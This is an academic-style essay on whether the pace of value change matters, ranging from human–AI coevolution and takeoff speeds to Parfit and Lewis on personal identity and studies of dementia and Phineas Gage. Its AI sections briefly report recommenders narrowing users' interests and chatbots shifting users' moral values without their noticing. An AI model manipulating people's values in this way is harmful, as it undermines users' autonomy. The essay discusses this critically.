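# Gradual and Abrupt Value Change in Human–AI Co-evolution: Does Pace Matter?

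## The question: does the speed of value change matter?

Human values change over a lifetime and across generations, and they may change a great deal as people live with AI systems, merge with them or hand decisions to them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the speed of such a change matters in itself. In one imagined future, everybody's values change in a single night. People no longer care about privacy or raising children, and they care about things that would bore or repel most people today. In another, humanity reaches exactly the same values over two hundred years, with each generation's values differing slightly from those of its parents.

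Many people will be horrified by a future in which values change overnight, but will find it merely strange if the same change takes two centuries. Since the outcome is the same, the difference must lie in how the change happens. But the two futures differ in more than speed, because two centuries allow time for argument, protest and second thoughts. If the slow change really is better, the reason may be its slowness or something that usually accompanies it.

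Value change means any change in what a person, a group or an AI system cares about for its own sake, whatever the cause. Value drift is value change that nobody chose and that does not come from reasons the earlier holder would accept. For example, someone who comes to love jazz after months of listening for the qualities a friend hinted at has changed values without drifting. Someone who takes a job for the money and ten years later cares only about status has probably drifted. *Value Drift*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, uses the term more broadly for changes in values or goals, "often in ways that weren't originally intended", and includes personal growth. The narrower definition excludes growth that the earlier person would have seen reason for, however large the change.

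### People and AI systems shaping each other

In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues define coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender system, software that picks the videos, products or routes a user sees. Companies train the recommender on people's choices, its suggestions affect what people choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training. Printing and television changed their users too, but Pedreschi and colleagues think this feedback loop runs faster than any before it, because companies can retrain an AI system with little or no human oversight. In a theoretical study they describe, a recommender with perfect information about its users' tastes quickly narrowed their interests, while some randomness in the users' choices and a larger pool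 of items slowed the narrowing. Slower narrowing benefits users in the meantime, but their interests still end up narrow unless something else intervenes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences through interaction at every level, from momentary wants to identity and abstract values, so a system that aims to satisfy preferences also helps to form them.

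AI systems can slow value change as well as cause it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, an average over the past that gives recent values more weight, and its influence pulls the user back towards that estimate. Meanwhile social conditions move, and with them the set of values that would suit those conditions best. If conditions move at a steady speed $v$, a single user's values trail behind by

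$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ the rate at which it updates its estimate, and $w$ the rate at which the user learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05) the lag comes to forty time steps' worth of movement. Without an assistant it would be twenty.

Slow value change is harmful in this model, partly because the model assumes that people do better the more closely their values fit their conditions. Someone who thought the new conditions should be resisted could see the same lag as steadfastness. The extreme case is lock-in, in which a set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on LessWrong, therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change.

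### Total change, pace and step size

The word "gradual" conflates three quantities. Total change is the distance between the starting and ending values. Pace is how much values change per unit of time. Step size is how much they change between consecutive opportunities for someone to assess the change.

Suppose a person's concern for privacy stands at 80 on a scale of 100 and ends at 20. The total change is 60 points on any of these schedules:

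| What happens | Step size | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| The whole change comes overnight | 60 points | 60 points a night |
| Concern falls by one point a minute, with a moment to consider after each point | 1 point | 60 points an hour |
| Concern slides steadily over forty years, and the person takes stock after twenty years and at the end | 30 points | 1.5 points a year |
| Concern slides steadily over forty years, and the person takes stock every year | 1.5 points | 1.5 points a year |

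The one-hour change is fast but goes in small steps. The forty-year slide with a single look halfway is slow but goes in large steps, even though nothing ever jumps. Step size therefore depends on somebody looking, and a slow pace doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Speed and step size are not wholly independent, because a minute is too short for most people to assess anything, and at some speed small steps stop being steps in any useful sense. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on AI progress, uses the face of Mount Everest to show that smooth change need not be slow. Height changes continuously along the face, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

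Total change also needs careful measurement, because values can move a long way and still end up near where they began. In the smooth version of their simulation, Tomašev and colleagues move the best-fitting values by 0.002 units per time step in a random direction. Over 10,000 steps the values move 20 units in total, but random moves largely cancel, so they typically end up only about 0.2 units from the starting point. One of the simulation's sudden shocks moves them 0.8 units at once. The small moves would cover that distance in 400 steps if something kept pushing them in the same direction.

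It is easy to mix these quantities up when writing rules to limit AI influence. Kanwal and Tran propose one limit on the total change that an AI system induces and another on its speed. Both use the gap, at each time step, between a person's expected preferences and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Their speed limit caps the size of that gap but not how fast it may widen, so a system could push someone all the way to the cap in a single step and still comply. Their limit on total change, which adds up the gaps over all the steps, does more to favour slow change. Over ten steps, an immediate shift of 0.1 that persists adds up to 1.0, while a shift that grows by 0.01 a step to the same end adds up to 0.55.

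### What a change might preserve

Whether slow change is better also depends on what one hopes will come through it. There are at least five candidates:

- the same person, so that whoever holds the new values is still the one who held the old
- the content of the values, meaning that people go on caring about the same things
- the original holder's approval on reflection
- the power to steer, meaning the ability to halt or redirect the change
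- the good actually realised, such as the friendships, knowledge or pleasure that the world in fact contains

The two futures described at the start have the same final values by stipulation, so speed cannot make a difference to what those values are. If the overnight future is terrible because of the loss of privacy and family, the two-century future ends just as badly.

Approval is harder to assess because it depends on whose approval counts. In the slow future, each generation may endorse its own small move, judging by the values it held just before. Even with this stepwise endorsement, the first generation might have been horrified if it had seen the whole change. Reflective endorsement is a stricter standard, which requires that people with the original values would approve of the whole change after full information and careful thought. Kanwal and Tran use the same phrase to mean nearly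 the reverse, approval based on the preferences a person has at the end. A change thorough enough to make people glad of it would meet their condition, and only their other limits could rule it out.

It is easy to overestimate how much past generations could steer the future. bgarfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states would grow and social hierarchies harden. On this view, no generation really chooses the future while competitive pressure or random drift stays strong. "Losing control" to AI would then have to mean something more specific, for instance that individuals have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that humanity misses a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Farming spread slowly, but the slow pace did not give anyone control over the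 change.

One can roughly calculate how much delay adds to the good realised. If the old goods fade evenly over two hundred years, the slow future contains as much of them as a hundred years at full strength, while the overnight future contains none. That is a great deal for the people alive at the time, but very little relative to a future of a million years, in which the two worlds are alike almost throughout.

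### Four ways slowness could matter

Slow change might itself preserve identity. This idea appears in debates about mind uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, contrasts scanning a brain and running the result on a computer with replacing its neurons one at a time with tiny devices. Many people expect that they would survive the replacement but not the scan. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, use the intermediate case of replacing the whole brain instantly to argue that anyone who accepts or rejects one procedure should do the same with the other. Chalmers notes that gradual replacement might take years or only hours, so small steps define the procedure, whatever its duration. Uploading is also a limited guide to value change, because each artificial neuron,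 if all goes well, behaves exactly like the one it replaces, while every step in value change alters something and the alterations accumulate.

A more practical argument for slow change is that it gives people time to correct mistakes. But correction also requires someone to notice the mistake, still regard it as one, and be able to undo it. A slow change can weaken each of these conditions, most obviously the standard by which people would recognise the mistake. A sudden change that anyone could quickly reverse might be safer than a slow, irreversible one.

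Slowness may instead be a sign that reasons drove the change. People often need months to think through an argument or learn what an unfamiliar way of life is like, whereas a head injury can change their values at once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI systems with moral judgements that vary over time, allows that a gradual shift may reflect legitimate construction of preferences, in which case an AI system should ideally follow the later judgements. It judges the shift by the mechanism behind it. That seems right, because pace is an unreliable sign of legitimacy. One conversation can give someone an excellent reason to change, and years of flattery can corrupt their values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, uses evidence other than pace to tell distorted values from developed ones, including whether users later describe feeling "talked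 into" a moral position. People can report that feeling after a slow change as easily as after a quick one.

The last possibility, that slowness may simply hide the change, counts against slow change. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, describes experiments in which people cheated at double the rate when opportunities to cheat began small and grew. Cheating is behaviour, so the participants' values may not have changed, and the experiments bear more on step size than on pace. Still, they suggest that people accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once. Quick changes can also go unnoticed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found shifts in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, and participants apparently did not notice the influence.

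### Slow and fast takeoff

In discussions of AI, "gradual" and "abrupt" usually describe takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, and the economy changes along the way. A fast takeoff takes perhaps days or months, which gives society little chance to adjust. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the feedback loop behind both, in which AI systems do one per cent of the work of building their successors, later five or fifty per cent, and eventually all of it.

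In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure the distinction. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a sharp acceleration. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the measure can also mislead. AI might improve steadily for years with little effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it, so output would jump without a sudden advance in the technology.

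Some writers think a slow takeoff, in which AI abilities grow gradually, is safer than a fast one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case that humanity should want a slow takeoff to begin soon (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything humans can). But human values could change much more slowly than AI abilities or, if AI systems became very persuasive, faster.

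One view is that a change in values can be acceptable if it happens slowly, even if the same change would be catastrophic if it happened suddenly. The opposing view is that a slow loss is still a loss. This disagreement recurs in the exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith over values that drift across generations, and in the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence to AI systems bit by bit.

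## A very long life: Lewis's Methuselah and Parfit's spectrum

A person who lived for many centuries could lose every memory, ambition and value they started with, without changing much in any one year. The best-known example is from the philosopher David Lewis's essay "Survival and Identity", in which Methuselah lives for 969 years, like the biblical figure. New memories crowd out old ones, and his opinions and aims fade too, so that after about 137 years hardly anything links him to the man he was. Nobody manipulates him and nothing sudden happens to him, so if slowness alone preserves a person through a complete change of values, it should preserve Methuselah.

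### Why Lewis finds many people in one body

Lewis thinks that many different people live in Methuselah's body. He arrives at this odd conclusion by trying to keep two answers to the question of what matters in survival and to show that they always agree. The first answer is that people want there to be someone later whose memories, beliefs and desires follow on from their own. The second, which is common sense, is that they want the later person to be them.

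To do so he divides lives into short stages. Lewis (1983) explains in *Philosophical Papers* that a person-stage walks, talks and thinks as a person does, but doesn't last long. Two stages are R-related if the right mental links hold between them, and I-related if they belong to the same person. Lewis argues that these two relations always coincide. The New York University course handout *Lewis* (2001) points out that all the stages of any one person are therefore R-related to one another. For Lewis, a person is the largest possible collection of stages that all stand in this relation to each other. The collection has to be the largest possible because otherwise part of a person's life, such as all their Tuesdays, would count as a separate person.

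There are almost no mental links between Methuselah at 100 and Methuselah at 800, so on this definition they can't be the same person. Suppose two stages are R-related when they are no more than 137 years apart. Then every stretch of 137 years is a person: one from birth to 137, another from 1 to 138, and so on up to the one from 832 to 969. If we count only those who begin at birth or on a birthday, there are 833, and on an ordinary day in the middle of Methuselah's life 137 of them share his body. If a stretch can begin at any moment, the number is infinite.

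Lewis softens this result by the way he counts persons. *Survival and Identity*, a set of course notes on his essay, explains that two persons are identical at a time if they share their stage at that time, so Lewis counts only one man at any given moment.

The figure of 137 years is arbitrary. Mental links weaken gradually, and Lewis allows that belonging to the same person can also be a matter of degree, but counting persons requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 120 years there would be 850 persons instead of 833, yet Methuselah would remember and want the same things.

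Noonan shows in *Personal Identity* that some crowding follows whatever the cut-off. Imagine a ceremony each year that names the person in Methuselah's place, from M1 to M900. M1 is not M900, but no single year changes Methuselah so much that the same person couldn't be there before and after it. So somebody seems to be there in both year 1 and year 2, somebody in both year 2 and year 3, and so on. If nobody lasts from year 1 to year 900, the person from year 1 must cease to exist at some point, say at the end of year 300. But somebody is there in both year 300 and year 301, and that must be someone else, so two people are present in year 300.

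Lewis could have avoided counting many persons in Methuselah's life by treating persons the way he treats trains. When making a different point, he writes that a train is the largest collection of cars joined by couplings. The first and last cars aren't coupled directly, but a chain of couplings between them is enough to make them part of the same train. If a chain of mental links were enough for a person, Methuselah would be one person from birth to death.

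### Connectedness and continuity

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the couplings and the chain different names. A direct psychological link holds when someone remembers an experience they had, carries out an intention they formed, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness means that such links hold, and it comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand links to the same person yesterday, or only one.

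Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are enough links. He doesn't think anyone can say exactly how many are enough, but he counts it as sufficient if there are at least half as many as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Parfit needs the chain because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. But Parfit can be strongly connected to himself yesterday, and have been strongly connected then to himself the day before, and so on, without being strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, because too few of his memories and aims from that time remain. The chain of these daily connections, which is continuity, does reach back twenty years. On the psychological view of personal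 identity, it makes him the same person he was then, provided that it has the right kind of cause and that nobody else is continuous with him in the same way.

Parfit uses "Relation R" to mean connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and he argues that any cause will do. He holds that Relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival. The term is ambiguous in Methuselah's case, because from youth to old age he has unbroken continuity but almost no connectedness.

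### Three spectra

In a further argument that bears on Lewis's cut-off, Parfit describes three ranges of imaginary operations. Within each range, each operation differs only slightly from the next.

Parfit's Psychological Spectrum adapts a case that Bernard Williams used against the psychological view of identity. A surgeon can flip any number of switches in a patient's brain. Each switch replaces a few memories with ones that fit Napoleon's life and makes the patient's character a little more like Napoleon's. After two switches, the patient is slightly deluded and more bad-tempered, but obviously still alive. After all of them, no psychological link with the original patient remains. It is hard to believe that flipping one more switch could make the difference between surviving and ceasing to exist. If no single switch does, the patient survives even when all of them are flipped, and survival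 doesn't require psychological links.

The Physical Spectrum applies the same reasoning to the view that a person survives only if enough of their brain does. In different cases, surgeons replace 1, 50 or 99 per cent of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. In the last case, they destroy the whole brain and body and build a replica from new matter. The patient's memories and character are the same in every case. No percentage seems to be the point at which the patient dies, so survival doesn't seem to require the same brain either.

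The Combined Spectrum shows that this way of reasoning can't be right in every case. Here the new cells differ from the old, and the more of them the surgeons put in, the more the patient resembles Greta Garbo at thirty, in body and mind. At the far end, the surgeons destroy the patient and build a replica of Garbo, and the patient clearly does not survive. So either some exact number of cells separates life from death, though no experiment could find it, or the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle of the range.

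Parfit finds the sharp boundary much harder to believe. He compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover the situation, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, and someone who knew all about the members and their meetings would not be missing any fact. If the comparison holds, it may be neither true nor false that Methuselah at 230 is the person he was at 100, and Lewis's 137 years would be a decision about how to use the word "person".

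The spectra are lists of alternative operations, not stages of a slow process. In each operation the surgeon makes all the changes at once, so the spectra vary the total amount of change but not its pace. When Parfit does consider time, he says that a wooden ship is still the same ship after carpenters have repaired it bit by bit for fifty years and none of the original wood remains.

The same should hold for the Garbo case. If surgeons replaced a few cells a day for years, the patient would be strongly connected each day to the patient of the day before. On the version of the psychological view that allows any cause, the woman at the end would be the original patient. If the surgeons produced the same woman in one afternoon, the original patient would be dead. Of all the cases in Parfit's book, this one best supports the idea that the pace of a change can matter as well as its result.

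### How fast is too fast?

A rough calculation gives the schedule that Parfit's definition requires. Suppose that a person always has the same number of direct links from one day to the next, because new memories, aims and values replace those that are lost, and that every link is equally likely to be lost. Nearly all the links survive a normal day, so the condition for continuity is roughly that at least half of them survive each day.

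If 98 per cent of the links survive each year, the share of the original links left after $t$ years is $0.98^t$, which is 49 per cent after 35 years and 13 per cent after 100. If only 60 per cent survive each day, the chain still holds, but the share left after $d$ days is $0.6^d$, which falls below 1 per cent by the tenth day.

| Links that survive | For how long | Original links left | Continuity |
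|---|---|---|---|
| 98% each year | 35 years | 49% | holds |
| 98% each year | 100 years | 13% | holds |
| 98% each year | 137 years | 6% | holds |
| 98% each year | 969 years | about 3 in a billion | holds |
| 60% each day | 4 days | 13% | holds |
| 60% each day | 10 days | 0.6% | holds |
| 40% overnight | 1 night | 40% | breaks |

Real losses would be less even. People tend to keep their native language and much of their temperament for life, so the share of links that remains would probably level off above zero. But the simple version still shows how the two relations differ. Connectedness between the start and the end depends on the total lost by then, and four days of fast change can remove as much as a century of slow change. Continuity depends on how much is lost at a time. Someone who loses 51 per cent of their links in one night fails the test for continuity, while someone who loses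 30 per cent of their remaining links on each of two nights passes, even though both end up with 49 per cent.

The person in the last row has kept three times as many links as the person after a hundred slow years. Yet the definition, applied strictly, implies that only the person with fewer links has survived. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably cares more about connectedness than continuity.

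The speed limit also allows very fast change. Ten days at 60 per cent pass the test as easily as two centuries do, so anyone who thinks two centuries much better than ten days must have a reason other than continuity.

An overnight change of values might not break the limit, because values are only a few of a person's thousands of links. If every link counts equally, people who woke up with new values but their old memories, skills and habits would still be strongly connected to themselves the day before. Continuity would then hold even in the future where everybody's values change in a single night.

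The cause of a change may matter as well as its size. On a narrower version of the psychological view, continuity of character survives even a radical change if the change has a normal cause, such as growing older, responding to experience or working deliberately on oneself, but not if the change is unwanted and comes from tampering with the brain. Someone who holds this version can object to the overnight future without mentioning speed.

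### How much a weakly connected future matters

Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity both matter, and he knows of no argument that one matters more. But he argues that continuity isn't enough. Suppose that two days from now he will remember only the day before. The chain of memories will be unbroken, but he would deeply regret losing the rest of his past. He would also regret ceasing to love the people he now loves, or giving up his strongest aims, even if continuity was never broken. These regrets are good evidence that a gradual change can still be a loss.

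In *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, Campbell (2001) defends what he calls the standard view, that connectedness is necessary neither for being the same person nor for what matters in survival. On this view, a future person with no direct psychological link to you can still preserve what matters in your survival. Campbell also argues that Lewis can't reconcile his many overlapping persons with common sense by counting stages instead of persons, and that Lewis's view leads to further absurdities.

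If Campbell is right, Methuselah benefits greatly from changing slowly, because the unbroken chain can preserve what matters until he is 969, but if Lewis is right, it preserves what matters for not much more than 137 years. Campbell and Parfit may disagree less than they seem to, since a relation can be worth having without being necessary, just as people can survive a house fire and still lose a great deal in it.

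The usual theory of rational self-interest requires people to care equally about every part of their lives, even a future self to whom they have few links. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit defends people who care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. He thinks Lewis's use of Methuselah makes the weakening of links look like a problem only for extraordinary lives. Links weaken in every life, though seldom as completely as in Methuselah's. Parfit argued that when an important relation weakens, it can't be irrational to think that the relation matters less.

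Parfit later gave up that argument. In *Reasons and Persons* he credits Shelly Kagan with showing that it begs the question. Someone might hold that the weakening of links in ordinary lives is an exception to the principle, and repeating the principle doesn't refute an alleged exception. Parfit compares repeating it to drawing many white marbles from a jar and then insisting that the last one, which is black, must be white because they all are.

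He keeps the conclusion and supports it with an example. Suppose he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness is one of his two reasons for caring about his own future, and there will be much less of it in forty years, so it can't be irrational for him to care less about the later pain. A critic could reply that this comes close to restating the claim, but would still have to explain why connectedness should give him just as strong a reason to care when there is much less of it.

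Parfit's claim permits people to care less but doesn't require them to. It also applies equally to slow and fast change. Someone who matched their concern exactly to their surviving links would give a weight of 13 per cent to their future self, whether at the end of a slow century or of four fast days.

The slow schedule does give such a person more time close to who they were. If each year counts in proportion to the original links that remain, the first century on the slow schedule is equivalent to about 43 years with all of those links intact. The fast schedule is equivalent to less than two days, however long it runs. This benefit of delay can be large for someone with an ordinary lifespan.

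### Change towards an ideal

Max More, in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), accepts most of Parfit's account of what persons are, but thinks people can reasonably care about a future self more than the number of links alone would justify. He describes two futures, several decades away, in both of which you keep 40 per cent of your present attributes. In one, you have shed characteristics you find ignoble and gained abilities and dispositions you want. In the other, you have declined and lost much of your good nature. You are equally connected to both future selves, but More thinks it is reasonable to care more about the one closer to your ideal. He thinks tying concern tightly to connectedness would encourage stagnation.

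More also objects to counting all links equally, because values and long-term projects shape a person more than memories or everyday beliefs do, and some changes are only changes of method. More gives the example of a computer analyst who leaves the CIA to lobby for changes in American schools. His daily routine, clothes and conversation all change, but he may still be acting on the same fear that American society is becoming corrupt, and have decided that schools are a better place to fight it. If so, he has hardly changed on a weighted count. But if values carry much of the weight, losing all of them overnight could break continuity after all, even with every memory intact.

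For More, continuity is enough for survival, though some connectedness is also desirable. More allows that a person may reasonably care little about a continuous later self with repulsive values, such as the contented conservative whom a young radical fears becoming. It therefore matters whose ideal the later self is closer to, and More means the ideal the person holds now. If the ideal shifts along the way, someone could move towards their ideal every year and end up as a person they would once have despised. More's reply therefore defends changes that the original person would welcome, whether fast or slow. More also distinguishes changes that others force on a person from those that the person starts, or at least integrates with the rest of their character. Integration usually takes time, so slowness can help indirectly.

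The reply helps Methuselah less than it helps someone who lives to eighty. More also argues that people have reason to care about their distant selves because they can value their lives as wholes, and so take on marriages, children and work that lasts for decades. More concedes that valuing a very long life as a whole may make little sense, because people may be unable to imagine what they will become or want. They might still value a few open-ended aims, such as improving themselves, and the longest stretch of life they can picture from human experience. Beyond that stretch, Methuselah has no definite ideal for his later selves to approach.

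### From persons to nations

Parfit also imagines immortals, whose bodies last forever but whose direct psychological links last only about five hundred years. When one of them mentions having once explored the Himalayas, listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers it or had a similar character at the time. Parfit suggests that they use "I" only for the parts of their lives to which they are now closely connected, and call the rest earlier selves. He compares this to dividing one country's history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. But he admits that this way of talking suits only lives with sharp breaks. When the links fade smoothly, there is no date at which one self ends, and one can only describe how much connection is left.

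Parfit compares persons to nations throughout his discussion of identity. On his account, a nation exists just because its citizens live together in certain ways on its territory, and a person exists because there is a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Both last through time because various connections hold, some of them matters of degree. Most people already think of nations this way, so Parfit uses them to make the claim about persons easier to believe. To learn anything from the comparison about the future of a civilization, one has to reason from persons to nations instead.

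Modern Austria is just as much Austria as the country the Habsburgs ruled, but Parfit thinks a descendant of the emperors would be right to call this trivial. The shared name doesn't show how much of the old country is left. A civilization two hundred years from now could likewise descend from the present one without a break and share none of its values. As with the club, there might be no answer to whether it was still the same civilization. People deciding how much to care about it would do better to ask which values, memories and institutions had lasted.

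Noonan's doubts about the comparison concern persons more than nations. Citizens can exist without a nation, but an experience seems to need someone to have it, much as a dent needs a surface. If so, experiences don't make up a person the way citizens make up a nation. One can accept this and still think that a civilization is nothing over and above its people and the relations between them.

Other differences do affect what carries over. Someone who expects to be in pain in forty years can anticipate feeling it, which is a large part of why people care about their own survival. A civilization can't anticipate experiences in this way, although its members can, each within their own life. The links over time also differ, because memories and intentions normally stay within one person, while societies pass on their values through upbringing, laws and books. A reader can learn directly from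 someone who died two thousand years ago, so a society can recover a value that nobody has held for centuries. Methuselah could read about his past in an old diary, but that would not bring back his memories of it.

Methuselah also differs from a society in that he has to live through his whole transformation. A society can replace all its values over two centuries without any of its members changing theirs, if each generation keeps the values it grew up with and the next grows up with slightly different ones. An overnight change happens to people who are already alive and cuts psychological links within each of them. Slow change can spare them that, an advantage with no counterpart in a single long life, although they still lose whatever they hoped would outlast them.

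## Slow change in real people: dementia, brain injury and earlier values

Dementia can take away much of a person's memory, character and values within a decade. It usually advances slowly, but that is little consolation to most families, which is why the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses dementia as a warning about gradual enhancement. A brain injury can do similar damage in a second. Friends of Phineas Gage, an American railroad worker, said he was "no longer Gage" after an explosion drove an iron rod through his frontal lobe in 1848.

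### What the relatives of patients notice

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 people, mostly spouses, whether someone close to them with a brain disease still seemed to be the same person. They recruited the respondents through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage honesty, empathy and social restraint, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and so served as a comparison. On average, the respondents had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

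The respondents rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits and answered four more questions about whether the patient still seemed the same. Strohminger and Nichols then compared the 15 traits that people associate most with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 they associate least with it, such as curiosity, humour and energy.

| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
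|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Respondent still knows who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Patient seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Changes are deep, not superficial (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |

Averaged over the four questions, frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, and from Alzheimer's by just under half a standard deviation. The three groups had about equal trouble with everyday life, so general severity doesn't explain these gaps.

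A statistical model then estimated how each symptom related to perceived change of identity, with the other symptoms held equal. One standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change of identity, compared with 0.15 for loss of language. Memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

The result for memory is less secure than the one for morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the best predictor, at 0.52. Memory loss was at 0.28, which Strohminger and Nichols couldn't distinguish from zero with only 114 patients, though a larger survey might. The same respondents rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a spouse's general unhappiness could have affected both answers. Strohminger and Nichols checked whether a worsening relationship explained the sense of lost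 identity. The data fitted better with the sense of lost identity worsening the relationship, but a single survey can't establish which came first.

The model also provides indirect evidence about pace, because it includes how long each patient had been ill. If two patients have changed equally, the one who has been ill longer has changed more slowly on average. So if slow change helped patients seem like the same person, relatives should have reported less loss of identity when the illness was longer. The effect of duration was almost zero (−0.015). This evidence is weak, because all three diseases take years and the survey included nobody who had changed overnight.

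### Gage for worse and for better

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that people deny that Gage was still Gage partly because he got worse. In an experiment with 140 participants, some read about a kind man called Phineas who enjoys harming people after an accident, and the others read about a cruel Phineas who enjoys helping people afterwards. Participants then rated the change on a scale from 1 (one person had changed) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed and the man after the accident was someone else). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better. The difference was modest (0.36 standard deviations), and both averages were on the "same person" side of the scale.

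Tobia found a similar gap, 3.63 against 2.85, with a story about a Russian nobleman who loses the ideals of his youth over many years. Direction therefore seems to matter in slow change as well as sudden change. The difference in averages between the two stories can't be attributed to speed, because the stories differ in almost everything else, and the question about the Russian also concerned a promise.

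People also consider whether the person approves of the change. In an experiment in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants judged how much the identity of a man called Jim had changed when his moral character changed. If Jim endorsed the change, their ratings were nearly the same whether he had become good (76.0) or bad (75.5). If he didn't, participants rated becoming bad as the greater change, though these effects were small.

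Slowness might affect such judgements by giving people longer to expect a decline. *Personal Change and the Continuity of Identity* reports that getting worse disrupts people's sense of continuity more than getting better does, but that the difference shrinks when they expect to get worse. A sudden decline that someone expected, such as a known side effect of an operation, might therefore disrupt that sense no more than a slow one.

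The usual story about Gage leaves out that he later worked for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile. A report from shortly before his death implies that his worst mental changes were temporary. University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* describes a woman who suffered severe frontal damage at 17 and behaved without inhibition for years. Following a strict written routine for two years enabled her to look after herself and do her own housework and shopping. People can therefore sometimes recover partly from a sudden injury, whereas frontotemporal dementia only gets worse, even when it advances slowly.

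### Experiments that vary the speed

Psychologists have tested how the direction and content of a moral change affect judgements of identity, but apparently not the effect of its speed. The closest experiments are about animals. Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, told students that fumes from a spaceship had altered some alien creatures called Tristals. In one version, all the features changed at once. In the other, half changed first and the rest later. Students were more likely to say that the final creatures were still Tristals if they had seen the halfway stage.

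With crows, the result was the opposite. After a toxic accident, the crows' descendants came to look nothing like crows, either within one generation or over several. Students were more likely to call the final creatures crows if the change had been fast. In a further experiment, 50 of the 51 students in the slow group agreed that the halfway creatures were crows, but they were still less willing than the fast group to call the final ones crows.

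Pothos and colleagues suggest that a halfway stage makes the first and last forms seem more alike, and that people judge by this similarity when they know nothing about a creature. But people know that new species evolve slowly and that accidents can change how an animal looks without changing what it is. It is hard to say how people would reason about a person's values. They might see a slow change of values as ordinary growing up, or they might see it as a real change of character but see a sudden one as a symptom. The comparison between aliens and crows is also imperfect, because students saw the aliens as diagrams but had to imagine the crows. And all these experiments tested whether people think a creature still belongs to its kind, not whether they think it is still the same individual.

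Other experiments vary how gradually conduct gets worse, and their results conflict. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009) reports that observers criticised other people's cheating less when it grew gradually than when it came abruptly. This finding calls for caution because Francesca Gino wrote the paper with Max Bazerman, and her co-authors have been checking where the data in their joint papers came from. Many Co-Authors has a page on this paper. In four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance directly than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people cheat more when the opportunities start small.

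### What people mean by "not the same person"

People also say "she's not the same person" of a friend who comes back from a semester abroad, and nobody takes them to mean that the friend has died. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, suspected that Tobia's participants meant something similar. They repeated the Gage experiment and again found more agreement that he was a different person when he got worse than when he improved (3.32 against 2.65). But when they asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and the two characters who argue about the case, about 92 per cent of participants answered "one", whether Phineas had become cruel or kind. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* points out that nobody would stop the man from withdrawing money from Phineas's bank account after the accident.

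De Freitas and colleagues (2018) defend a more literal reading, on which people believe that moral goodness defines a person, so someone who loses it is no longer that person. One way to test this is to ask about obligations. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reason that if "he is not the same person" were only exaggeration, it shouldn't affect what people think he owes or is owed. *The moral self and moral duties* examines the related question of what people think they owe to someone who has changed. It concludes that similarity alone can't explain the earlier findings, but notes that its design can't fully separate similarity from identity.

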